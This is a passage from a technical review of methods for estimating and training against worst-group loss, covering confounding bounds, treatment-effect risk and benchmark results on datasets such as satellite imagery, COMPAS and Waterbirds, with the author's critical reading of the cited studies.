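Li and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with five normally distributed features. A linear rule determines the label, but it is reversed for the 5% of people whose first feature is above 1.645. The model is a fixed linear classifier, the loss is the hinge loss (a surrogate like the logistic loss), and $Z$ is the first feature alone. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the true worst-group loss is 0.647. They drew samples of 1,000 to 256,000 people, 40 times at each size, and estimated the risk with boosted decision trees. The estimates approached the true value as the samples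 grew. However, their description matches the uncorrected estimator, and a single attribute is the easiest case, so the simulation provides little evidence about the correction or the accuracy of the intervals.

Li and colleagues examined whether a simple formula for dosing warfarin is as safe as more complex models. The right dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten. Earlier research on the same data, from 4,788 patients, had found that linear regression predicted doses about as well on average as more complicated methods. Li and colleagues compared linear regression with ridge regression, boosted trees and random forests, using the squared error in the square root of the dose. They let $Z$ include every recorded feature, such as age, race, genetic markers and medical history.

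Linear regression, the simplest model, matched the others at every group size down to 5%, which supports using it. But for every model the loss rose steeply in small groups, to as much as six times the average at 5%. A group of that size has about 240 patients, and a regression on all the features has little data to learn from. If the regression picked the wrong patients, the corrected figure would tend to be too low, so the true worst group may have an even higher loss.

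### Satellite images and CLIP

Their largest experiment uses satellite photographs of buildings and land in 62 categories, taken from the Functional Map of the World dataset. The models were trained on 76,863 images from up to 2013. Li and colleagues estimated worst-group losses on 11,483 other images from the same years, then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

Three of the four models started from networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two of these are DenseNets, one trained to minimize the average loss (ERM) and the other with an added penalty meant to make it robust (IRM). The third is a DPN-68. The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, averages the parameters of two versions of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Only one of the two versions was trained on the satellite training images.

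CLIP started with a much lower average loss than the other three models, 1.6 against 2.4 to 2.8. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by changing its temperature, a setting that makes all its probabilities more or less confident, until its average loss matched the highest of the other three. They defined groups by location, region, year and cloud cover.

| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Loss, earlier images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
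|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

Average loss on the earlier images would have favored DenseNet IRM. CLIP had a much lower estimated worst-group loss, with a gap that grew as $\alpha$ shrank, and it then did best on the later images. Two further comparisons were each between a version of CLIP and an older network with about the same accuracy and loss on the earlier images. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CLIP's estimated worst-group loss was 3.47 against 5.05 for ResNet-18, and 3.54 against 6.07 for VGG-11. CLIP was also more accurate on the later images, by 5 and 3 points respectively.

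The temperature change probably accounts for part of CLIP's low worst-group loss. CLIP has 61% accuracy, but its average loss is 2.78 and barely rises in harder regions, which suggests that its probabilities are very flat. Spreading them evenly over all 62 categories would give every image the same loss, about 4.1, so the worst group would match the average. Li and colleagues attribute part of DenseNet's poor result to the opposite problem, very confident wrong predictions. Temperature doesn't change the most probable category, so it can't explain CLIP's higher accuracy on later images. The check therefore picked out the right model here, but a version based on accuracy would be more convincing. Li and colleagues leave that to future work because yes-or-no errors make the regression harder.

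The histograms also show that the regression underestimated the most extreme losses, more severely for DenseNet than for CLIP. According to the appendix, this experiment also averaged the uncorrected estimates. Correcting them would probably have widened CLIP's lead.

Adding the true category to region and year in $Z$ raised the worst-group loss sharply for every model, because some kinds of building are much harder to recognise than others. Replacing the category with a numerical encoding of its name, so that similar categories could share information, made no significant difference.

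### Groups that look safe

An audit of this kind reweights existing examples, so it can miss a weakness that few of them expose. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) adds new examples instead. Mansouri trained five copies of a small image network in the ordinary way to classify Waterbirds pictures. For each copy, the audit considered the groups with good validation results and selected the one whose evidence about the bird overlapped most with evidence about the background. It selected water birds on water all five times, and Mansouri fixed that choice before any further testing.

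Accuracy on the group's held-out pictures was 92.0%. Mansouri then cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on other water backgrounds and 40.6% on land. A loss-based group audit would have passed this group unless the sample had enough water birds on land to fill the high-loss tail.

The elaborate selection rule wasn't necessary, because only two of the four groups met the requirement for good results, and choosing the one with the lower accuracy led to the same group every time. The audit also needed background labels, and someone had to suspect that the background mattered.

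### The worst-off group of a treatment

Economists and medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment helps on average but may harm some people. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, replace the expected loss with the *conditional average treatment effect*,

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid X = x],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment. If lower outcomes are better, the *worst-case treatment effect* is the CVaR of $\mu(X)$. Suppose effects across people's characteristics are normally distributed with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The treatment works on average, but in the worst 90% of the population the average effect is about +0.095, which is harmful. (The paper prints 0.184, which doesn't match the normal distribution.)

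Estimation again combines a regression, a tail average and a correction, but nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment. The correction therefore has to use each person's one observed outcome. Let $A$ be 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and let $e(x)$ be the probability of treatment for people with characteristics $x$. The term added for each person is

$$\hat\tau(X)\left[\frac{A}{\hat e(X)}\big(Y-\hat\mu_1(X)\big) - \frac{1-A}{1-\hat e(X)}\big(Y-\hat\mu_0(X)\big)\right],$$

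where $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ predict the outcomes of treated and untreated people. Dividing by the probability of treatment makes up for the people whose corresponding outcome is missing. The method needs every kind of person to have some chance of either treatment, and no unrecorded factor may affect both the treatment and the outcome.

Jeong and Namkoong prove the $1/\sqrt n$ rate under the same $n^{-1/3}$ and density conditions, and show that no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. Knowing the treatment probabilities, as in a randomized trial, doesn't lower this minimum variance, $\sigma_\alpha^2$. They use it to plan study sizes. Detecting a worst-case benefit of size $\epsilon$ takes at least $6.2\,\sigma_\alpha^2/\epsilon^2$ participants, for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

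In one application they study whether enrolling in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, increases visits to the doctor. Survey data from 2009 on 82,993 people, with 396 background variables, show a clear positive average effect. The effect is no longer statistically significant for the 80% of that population with the smallest effects. The average effect also lost significance in later surveys, as the shares of two groups with larger effects, Hispanic people and recent immigrants, fell. Enrolment was not random, so the result depends on the background variables capturing why people enrol.

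The other application is a randomized survey experiment that asked 20,783 Americans the same question about spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The word "welfare" made people more likely to say that the government spends too much, and the effect held for groups as small as 20% of the sample. The worst-case estimate hardly changed between regression methods, although the estimated effects for particular kinds of people differed by a factor of up to 25.

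All of this concerns groups that share recorded characteristics. Effects on the worst-affected tenth of individuals are harder to assess, because individual treatment effects are never observed. Comparing the lowest tenth of outcomes among treated people with the lowest tenth among untreated people doesn't measure the effect on any actual group. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, uses average effects conditional on recorded characteristics to derive the tightest possible upper and lower limits on the average effect among the worst-affected individuals. In a study of a hypothetical change to job-search counselling in France, these limits imply that the change would have a small average benefit but harm a substantial part of the population.

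## When the label rule differs between groups

The marginal guarantee assumes that people with the same input have the same label probabilities in every group. If the data leave out something that affects the label and is more common in some groups than in others, the assumption fails and the guarantee can be too low.

Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting from the type of crime whether offenders will reoffend, where the groups are races. Income, location and education also affect reoffending, and they vary with race. Suppose that everybody has the same record and that half have a stable address, which isn't in the data. Of those with a stable address, 20% reoffend, against 60% of the others. The overall rate is 40%, so a model that predicts no reoffending is wrong for 40% of people, and the marginal value is 40% at every $\alpha$. But the model's error rate is 60% for people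 without a stable address.

The assumption that the label rule is the same in every group is more plausible when people produce the label by looking at the input, because an annotator who sees only a photograph can't be influenced by facts outside it. It could still fail if annotators with different standards labeled the data of different groups.

### A hidden variable with a limited effect

Duchi and colleagues let $C$ stand for the relevant facts that the data leave out, and protect groups defined by $X$ and $C$ together. The worst-group value is then the CVaR of $\mu(X,C) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X, C]$, which nobody can estimate directly because $C$ is missing. They therefore assume that the data are *at most $\delta$-confounded*, meaning that

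$$|\mu(X) - \mu(X,C)| \le \delta$$

with probability 1. In the example $\delta$ is 0.2.

For a finished model, the consequence is simple. Raising every conditional risk by $\delta$ raises the CVaR by exactly $\delta$, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu(X,C)\big) \le \mathcal{W}^{\text{marg}}_\alpha + \delta.$$

In the example this gives 60%, the true value. The joint value is also an upper bound, so one can use whichever is lower.

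Training needs something else, because adding a constant to the objective doesn't change which model is best. The smoothness method lets the weights of two examples differ only in proportion to the distance between them. If a hidden variable affects the loss, two people with identical inputs can have different risks, so their weights should be able to differ too. Duchi and colleagues write each weight as $h(x) + f(x,c)$, where $h$ is smooth and $f$ lies between $-\delta^{p-1}$ and $\delta^{p-1}$. Any two weights can then differ by an extra $2\delta^{p-1}$. In the dual, where the matrix $B$ moves loss between examples, this becomes a flat fee on every move, whatever the distance:

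$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big(L^{p-1}\|x_i-x_j\|^{p-1} + 2\delta^{p-1}\Big)B_{ij}.$$

The printed lemma omits the exponent on the distance, which makes no difference at $p=2$. At $\delta = 0$ this is the marginal method. When $\delta$ is large enough, no move's benefit outweighs its penalty, so $B$ is zero and the objective is the joint one.

The earlier three-point example shows the effect. A is at 0 with a loss of 1, B at 0.1 with a loss of 9, and C at 1 with a loss of 6. With $L/\varepsilon = 2$, the optimal plan moved 3 units of loss from B to A.

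| $\delta/\varepsilon$ | Cost of moving 3 units from B to A | Objective | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.65 or more | Not worth moving | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The marginal method attributes B's high loss to chance because its neighbour A has a low loss. A larger $\delta$ allows for B belonging to a hidden group with high losses, so B gets more weight. B gets this extra weight even if its label is wrong.

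Proposition 4 of Duchi and colleagues gives a guarantee for a model chosen in advance. Let $T_C(\eta)$ be the $L^2$ tail norm of $\mu(X,C)$ above the threshold $\eta$, and let $\hat T_\delta(\eta)$ be the sample estimate with the flat fee. At $p=2$, with a probability of at least $1-2\gamma$ and for all $\eta$ between 0 and $M$ at once,

$$T_C(\eta) \le \max\left\{\varepsilon,\; \sqrt{1+\tau_n}\,\hat T_\delta(\eta) + \frac{c_1M^2}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{n}}\right\}, \qquad \tau_n = \frac{c_2M^2}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

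The estimate uses values of $L$ and $\delta$ that are smaller by the factor $\sqrt{1+\tau_n}$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. As in the unconfounded case, the bound is one-sided and doesn't depend on the number of features.

### A simulation with a known hidden variable

Duchi and colleagues tested this on a version of the regression in which the left group, 15% of people, has labels of exactly $|x_1|$. In the right group the label is $|x_1| + C$, where $C$ takes five values from −1 to 1 and is not an input to the model. For a line that fits the right group perfectly, the expected loss in that group is 0.6, but it is 1 for people with $C = \pm 1$ and 0 for people with $C = 0$. The true $\delta$ for that line is therefore 0.6.

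Duchi and colleagues trained models at $\alpha = 0.1$ with several values of $\delta$, and compared them with the marginal method, joint training and ordinary training. For the test, they fixed $C$ at one value and measured the average loss on the worst 5% of inputs. They report that the results roughly matched their expectations. As the hidden variable's influence grew, models trained with a larger $\delta$ had lower worst-case losses, while joint and ordinary training did worse.

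Joint training did poorly in this simulation even though it had the right target for the hidden groups as a whole. Here $X$ and $C$ together determine the label, so $\mu(X,C)$ is the loss, and the guarantee for groups defined by both equals the joint guarantee. The test, however, scored each value of $C$ separately. The simulation supports using an intermediate $\delta$ for that kind of test, but it doesn't establish that the joint objective is wrong when the label depends on a hidden variable.

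### Choosing δ

No amount of data on $X$ and $Y$ can determine $\delta$, because any variation in the loss at an input could be due to chance or to a hidden variable. In their simulation, Duchi and colleagues vary $\delta$.

One option is to work backwards from the highest acceptable error rate. If that rate is 25% and the marginal value is 17%, the conclusion holds for any hidden variable with a $\delta$ of up to 0.08. A subject expert can then judge whether a missing variable could plausibly have a larger $\delta$. Another option is to remove a recorded variable that resembles the missing one and measure how much the expected loss varies with it among people who are otherwise alike. This assumes that the missing variable matters no more than the recorded one. The most reliable option is to collect the missing variable for a small sample.

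### Which kind of change occurs in real data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of the accuracy a model loses in a new place or year is due to a changed label rule. It uses three prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey (whether a person earns over $50,000, has public health insurance, or moved house in the past year), plus data on road accidents and taxi rides.

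Their measurements use a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). It compares the two label rules on a *shared distribution* of inputs, which gives weight only to inputs that are common in both populations. Suppose 80% of the training population is young and 80% of the new population is old. The model's error rate for young people is 10% in both populations, but for old people it is 20% in the training population and 30% in the new one. The shared distribution is half young and half old.

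| Step | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Training inputs, training label rule | 12% |
| Shared inputs, training label rule | 15% |
| Shared inputs, new label rule | 20% |
| New inputs, new label rule | 26% |

The label rule accounts for 5 of the 14 points (36%), but this share depends on the choice of inputs. Changing the rule would account for 2 points on the training inputs and 8 on the new inputs.

By this measure, most losses of accuracy come from differences in the label rule. Among 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, these differences accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of pairs (the figure in the paper's introduction is 80%). The table shows the range across seven of the settings. Its last column is the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit, which measures how well a model's accuracy in the training population predicts its accuracy in the new one.

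| Task and change | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from the label rule | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
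| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, California, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last setting by changing the age mix, because they found few natural examples in which a change in inputs was the main cause of the drop. In this setting, the change in inputs alone still lowered performance by 11 points.

They suspect that missing variables explain such differences, and they found one when comparing California with Puerto Rico. The two label rules differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, law and education, where language matters. Their dataset had no variable for English proficiency, so they added it from the census bureau's survey. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the drop from California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference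 in South Dakota.

These results also suggest a scale for $\delta$. If a hidden variable is the only reason the label rule changes, the expected loss at any input in the new place is within $\delta$ of the expected loss at the same input in the old place. The part of the drop due to the label rule is an average of these differences, so $\delta$ must be at least that large. In the first five rows of the table, this lower bound is 7 to 16 points of error, and $\delta$ must be larger if the effect is uneven across inputs.

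Such a $\delta$ is a large correction to the marginal guarantee, but it is far below what the joint guarantee allows for. The income model's error rate in California is 18%, so its joint value at $\alpha = 0.1$ is already 100%.

A new place also need not be a subgroup of the sampled population. Puerto Rico is not part of a Californian sample, so a guarantee from that sample covers it only if its population is a limited reweighting of California's. In a nationwide sample, people in each state form a subgroup. If the data record the state, the model can use it as an input. Differences in label rules between states then become differences in inputs, which the marginal guarantee covers.

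For demographic groups within one dataset, the evidence is more favourable to the marginal guarantee. In each of five standard datasets, including the COMPAS data on reoffending, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group defined by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. The model did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group. They conclude that the label rule largely carries over.

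That conclusion is too strong here. Suppose 40% of people with a certain record reoffend in one group and 10% in another. The best prediction for them is "no" in both groups, so a model trained on either group does as well as possible on the other. But its error rate is 40% in the first group and 10% in the second, and a guarantee about expected loss depends on that difference.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in the label rule is ill-defined when the two populations' inputs do not fully overlap, and proposes alternatives that can be estimated from samples. An average can also hide a large drop in performance within one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether changed inputs or a changed label rule caused performance to fall by more than a user-set amount in any group above a user-set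 size, and searches for the variables responsible.

### How robust training did on these changes

Liu and colleagues compared 22 training methods, including CVaR and chi-square training, versions of both that discard outliers, and group DRO. The robust methods used small neural networks, and their results depended heavily on their hyperparameters. They were competitive in three of the seven settings (moving house, taxi rides and the constructed age change) and did worse in the others. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six, although they lost about as much accuracy as other models when the population changed. Choosing hyperparameters with data from the new population markedly improved the robust methods.

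Collecting data helped more consistently. Adding 250 examples from the region where the label rules differed most raised accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random Puerto Rico examples.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a linear trend between accuracy before and after the change on 15 tasks. This looks more optimistic than the $R^2$ values above, but both findings can hold. A trend across many tasks can arise because some tasks are harder than others in every population, whereas the $R^2$ values compare models on a single task and a single change.

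Namkoong later analyzed 10,000 robust models in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* and found that the type of model mattered much more than the set of shifts it was trained against. Robust training did not reliably improve results even in the state where a model did worst, although it is meant to improve worst-case results. The worst-case distributions did not resemble real states. Training tree models on one of them improved accuracy in the worst state on the insurance task, but greatly reduced accuracy across the states as a whole.

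This is evidence against relying on joint training to handle a changed label rule, even though the joint guarantee is the one that formally allows for it. The 22 methods did not include marginal training. Namkoong tried marginal training on chosen subsets of the variables, and the results varied a lot with the choice of subset.

### Limiting how far the label rule can move

A bound on the label probabilities themselves gives a sharper compromise than $\delta$. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, consider a sample that represents some people less than others, such as an online health survey that few people answer. Let $S = 1$ mean that a person is in the sample. Their model, *conditional $\Gamma$-biased sampling*, allows the recorded characteristics to affect the chance of inclusion without limit, but requires

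$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x, Y=y)}{\Pr(S=1 \mid X=x)} \le \Gamma.$$

It follows that each label's probability at a given input can differ between the sample and the population by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. The highest expected loss at an input is then

$$\mu_\Gamma(x) = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mu(x) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(\Gamma+1)}\big(\ell \mid X=x\big).$$

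At $\Gamma = 2$, the worst-case loss is half the average loss plus half the average of the worst third of losses. A classifier with a 5% error rate at some input has a worst-case error rate of 10% there.

When losses are never negative, $\mu_\Gamma(x)$ is at most $\Gamma\mu(x)$, so any group of size at least $\alpha$ whose label rule stays within this model's limit has an expected loss of at most $\Gamma\,\mathcal{W}^{\text{marg}}_\alpha$. In the missing-address example, the probability of reoffending rises from 40% to 60% and the probability of not reoffending falls from 60% to 40%, so $\Gamma = 1.5$ and the bound is again 60%.

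Sahoo and colleagues use the CVaR formula with a separate threshold for every input, and train one neural network to output the predictions and another to output the thresholds. If the model is flexible enough to fit each input separately, the solution is the same for any new mix of inputs, because the best prediction at one input doesn't depend on how common the others are. A less flexible model needs a weighted version of the formula.

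Their main argument against joint robustness is an example with two inputs. At each input the label is $y$ with probability 2/3 and $-y$ with probability 1/3, where $y$ is 4 at the first input and 10 at the second. Three quarters of people have the second input. Ordinary training with squared loss predicts 1.33 and 3.33. If the sample may contain too many positive labels, a cautious prediction should be closer to zero at both inputs. At $\Gamma = 1.5$ the conditional method predicts 0 for both. The joint method predicts 1.33 and 1.0, which leaves the first prediction unchanged and puts the two in the wrong order. This happens because errors are larger at the second input, so the joint worst case applies all of the allowed shift there.

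$\Gamma$ is easier to discuss than $\delta$ because it concerns who ends up in the data. Sahoo and colleagues mention surveys that overestimated vaccination, possibly because people who distrust health authorities were less likely to answer. An analyst can ask how much less likely such people were to answer than others with the same recorded characteristics.

They tested the method on predicting how long hospital patients stay in intensive care, with artificial changes to the population, and on predicting mental health scores. For the second, they trained on a large online survey with a low response rate and tested on a telephone survey with a higher one. In both cases the conditional method gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the original data and on the new population than the joint method. They could check the second result only because the telephone survey had recorded the same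 mental health measure.

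## What the training experiments found

Accuracy on a neglected group can rise for reasons other than the worst-group objective. The method may act as a regularizer, which keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely and can improve accuracy for every group. Or the experimenters may choose the method's settings using group labels, which are unavailable when the groups are unknown. The studies also differ in whether the tested group appears in the training data.

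### Groups that shrink because the model serves them badly

Hashimoto and colleagues study a feedback loop. Users who get poor predictions tend to leave, so they supply less data and the next model gives them less weight. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ users in round $t$ and an average loss of $R_k$, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of users who stay and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals.

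Two groups of equal size can become unequal under ordinary training. Suppose half of the users have a true value of −1 and half have a true value of 1. The model makes one guess for everyone and is trained on squared loss, and a user with expected loss $x$ stays with probability $e^{-x}$. A guess of 0 gives both groups a loss of 1, so their sizes could stay equal forever. But if chance raises the first group's share to $1/2+\delta$, training moves the guess to $-2\delta$. That group's loss falls to about $1-4\delta$, so more of its members stay, and a small lead grows by a factor of $3/e \approx 1.10$ each round.

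Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the same effect with a classifier. Two groups of equal size form separate clusters. One straight line classifies both fairly well, but the best line for one group does no better than chance on the other. In each round, 1,000 new users per group arrive, and existing users leave with a probability equal to their group's error rate. A group with error rate $R$ therefore levels off at $1{,}000/R$ users, or 2,000 at an error rate of 50% and 100,000 at 1%. With ordinary training, one group lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs.

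Training against a chi-square ball, with a threshold suited to $\alpha = 0.2$, kept accuracy at about 80%, and at 75% for a minority with only 1% of the data. The threshold was a logistic loss of 0.95, which only a wrong answer can have, so the model learned only from examples it clearly misclassified. This is safe here because every label is correct. Both methods used the same data and kind of classifier, so the difference must come from the objective.

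Hashimoto and colleagues also tested word suggestions on people. They used 366,361 tweets, each estimated to be in either African-American English or Standard-American English. For mixtures with between 10% and 90% African-American English, they trained one model in the ordinary way and one robustly. A thousand paid online workers then retyped ten tweets each with help from one of the models. Running the loop with live users would have cost too much, so they put the workers' answers into the formula above and simulated the rounds.

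For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other dialect. A group that gains $b$ new users each round and retains a constant fraction $\nu$ of its users levels off at $b/(1-\nu)$ users, so raising retention from 70% to 85% would double its long-run size.

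The evidence for real users is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The experimenters assigned the tweets, so a worker who typed African-American English did not necessarily speak it. According to the appendix, the satisfaction score came from a question about the paid task as a whole. Under robust training, workers were also happier with the minority dialect than with the majority one, apparently because they liked suggestions that completed slang. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the groups it protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination.

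### Typewritten digits, dog breeds and crime rates

Duchi and Namkoong replaced up to 10% of the 60,000 images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with typewritten digits, without marking which images were typewritten. They took features from a small neural network and trained only the final layer robustly, against a chi-square ball large enough to protect every group that makes up at least 1% of the data. The table shows error rates on new typewritten digits.

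| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ordinary | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ordinary | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Error on handwritten digits rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the objective did shift training toward the hidden group. The gain was small when the training data had no typewritten digits, and the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. Adding typewritten images helped more than the objective did. Sixty of them lowered the error under ordinary training by 5.2 points, and robust training on the same images lowered it by a further 1.7 points.

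The gains were larger on photographs of 120 dog breeds. The model consists of 120 yes-or-no classifiers, one per breed, and an answer counts as right if the true breed is among the five breeds with the highest scores. Robust training raised accuracy from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. Duchi and Namkoong suspect a regularization effect, because a method that gives up average performance to do better on the hardest examples should not improve the average this much.

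Class imbalance may be another cause. Each classifier trains on 100 pictures of its own breed and 11,900 of other breeds, so always answering "no" gives a low average loss. Robust training gives more weight to the 100 pictures, but so would reweighting by class, which the experiment did not include. The groups are also not hidden, because the breeds are the labels.

Duchi and Namkoong tested the tail of the error distribution directly with a regression on crime rates in 2,118 communities. They compared robust training with lasso, ridge and elastic net, three standard ways to limit the size of a model's coefficients. On held-out communities, robust training had a similar or slightly higher median error and a much smaller maximum error. The smaller maximum error probably comes from the robust objective, since the ordinary regularizers did not produce it.

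### The marginal method on simulated and real data

Duchi and colleagues first tested marginal training on the regression with a small left group and a noisy right group, adding up to 49 features that have no effect on the label. They trained at $\alpha = 0.3$ and measured the average conditional risk over the worst 5% of inputs. With ten features or fewer and at least about 500 examples, marginal training did much better than joint and ordinary training. With 50 features, it needed more than 1,000 examples to beat both. Its loss was at most 1.2 times that of a model trained with knowledge of the two groups for every size of worst group tested.

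These results are better than the slow theoretical rates would suggest, but the smoothness setting was chosen using 100,000 held-out labels, while the training sets had a few thousand. The choice did not need to be precise, however, since marginal training beat joint training over several orders of magnitude of $L/\varepsilon$.

A collection of word pairs allowed a similar test on real data, because 13 people had rated the similarity of each pair. The training set has 1,989 ratings of 153 pairs. Ordinary training did about as well as random guessing on the worst 5% of the test pairs. Joint training cut the error there by nearly half, and marginal training cut it further.

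This dataset suits the marginal method unusually well. The 13 ratings of a pair have identical inputs, and moving loss between identical inputs incurs no penalty, so the method averages out disagreement between raters however large $L$ is. It would lose this advantage if each pair had only one rating. The whole dataset has only 353 pairs, so the worst 5% contains at most 18.

Duchi and colleagues next tested on a group absent from training. They trained on 1,500 red wines to predict quality ratings from chemical measurements, then tested on white wines. Marginal training had a lower loss than joint and ordinary training on white wines as a whole and on the worst share of them, whatever the size of that share, for values of $L/\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 300. The guarantee cannot explain this, because no reweighting of red wines produces white ones. The smoothing probably helped the linear model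 generalize.

The last test uses the COMPAS data on reoffending, with linear classifiers and $\alpha = 0.4$. For each of seven yes-or-no attributes, Duchi and colleagues divided the test set into two groups and recorded the error on the group with the higher error, averaged over 100 random splits into training and test data. The table gives this error for ordinary training and the change in percentage points for the other methods.

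| Attribute | Ordinary training | Joint, CVaR | Joint, squared excess | Marginal, $L = 0.01$ | Marginal, $L = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +4.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | +9.6 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | +10.9 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | +9.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
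| Misdemeanor | 37.6% | +5.1 | +9.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Joint training raised the error on every attribute, and marginal training lowered it on six of the seven. In the table, marginal training slightly raised the error for "young" and lowered the error for "old" by about 1 point. This contradicts the accompanying text, which says that marginal training's largest reduction was 3 points, on the split between young and old. The error for "young" was also by far the highest under ordinary training, and none of the robust methods reduced it.

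The six improvements may not be worst-group gains either. Their ordinary errors are almost identical, which suggests that the worse side is often the large majority, such as everyone who is not Hispanic. In that case, part of the gain is better accuracy for nearly everybody. The smaller $L$ was also better on all seven attributes, and at $L = 0$ the method is ordinary training.

### Deep networks

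Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the widest comparison in *Change is Hard*, testing 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings for each method, kept the best and reran it three times. In their main comparison, no method had group labels for training or tuning, so methods that need groups, such as group DRO, treated the classes as the groups.

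The table shows accuracy on the worst named group for some of these methods. CelebA contains face photographs labelled by hair colour, with blond men as the rare group. CheXpert contains chest X-rays. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Deep feature reweighting keeps the features of an ordinary model and retrains only its last layer on balanced data. The last row comes from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), which lists the same figures for ordinary training on these three datasets.

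| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| CVaR training | None | 75.5% | 60.2% | 50.2% | 57.8% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO on classes | None | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting on classes | None | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 66.2% |
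| Group DRO on true groups | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 74.5% | – |

CVaR training did better than ordinary training on five datasets and worse on seven. Its average accuracy was lower because of two large losses, from 66% to 48% on a dataset of sentence pairs and from 80% to 66% on clinical notes. Without those two datasets, its average would be slightly higher, at 58.0% against 57.2%. It did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets whose test sets contain kinds of examples missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues found that no method made progress on that kind of shift.

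The table also shows how much of the gain comes from balancing classes and how much from group labels. On CheXpert, group DRO did as well treating classes as groups as it did with the true groups, so balancing the classes accounts for the whole 33-point gain. On Waterbirds, it gained 4 points with classes as groups and 22 with the true groups.

Deep feature reweighting came close to the true-group result on Waterbirds, but this may be due to the validation pictures it normally retrains on. These already show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, whereas 95% of birds in the training set are on the matching background.

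### An adversary that can only find simple groups

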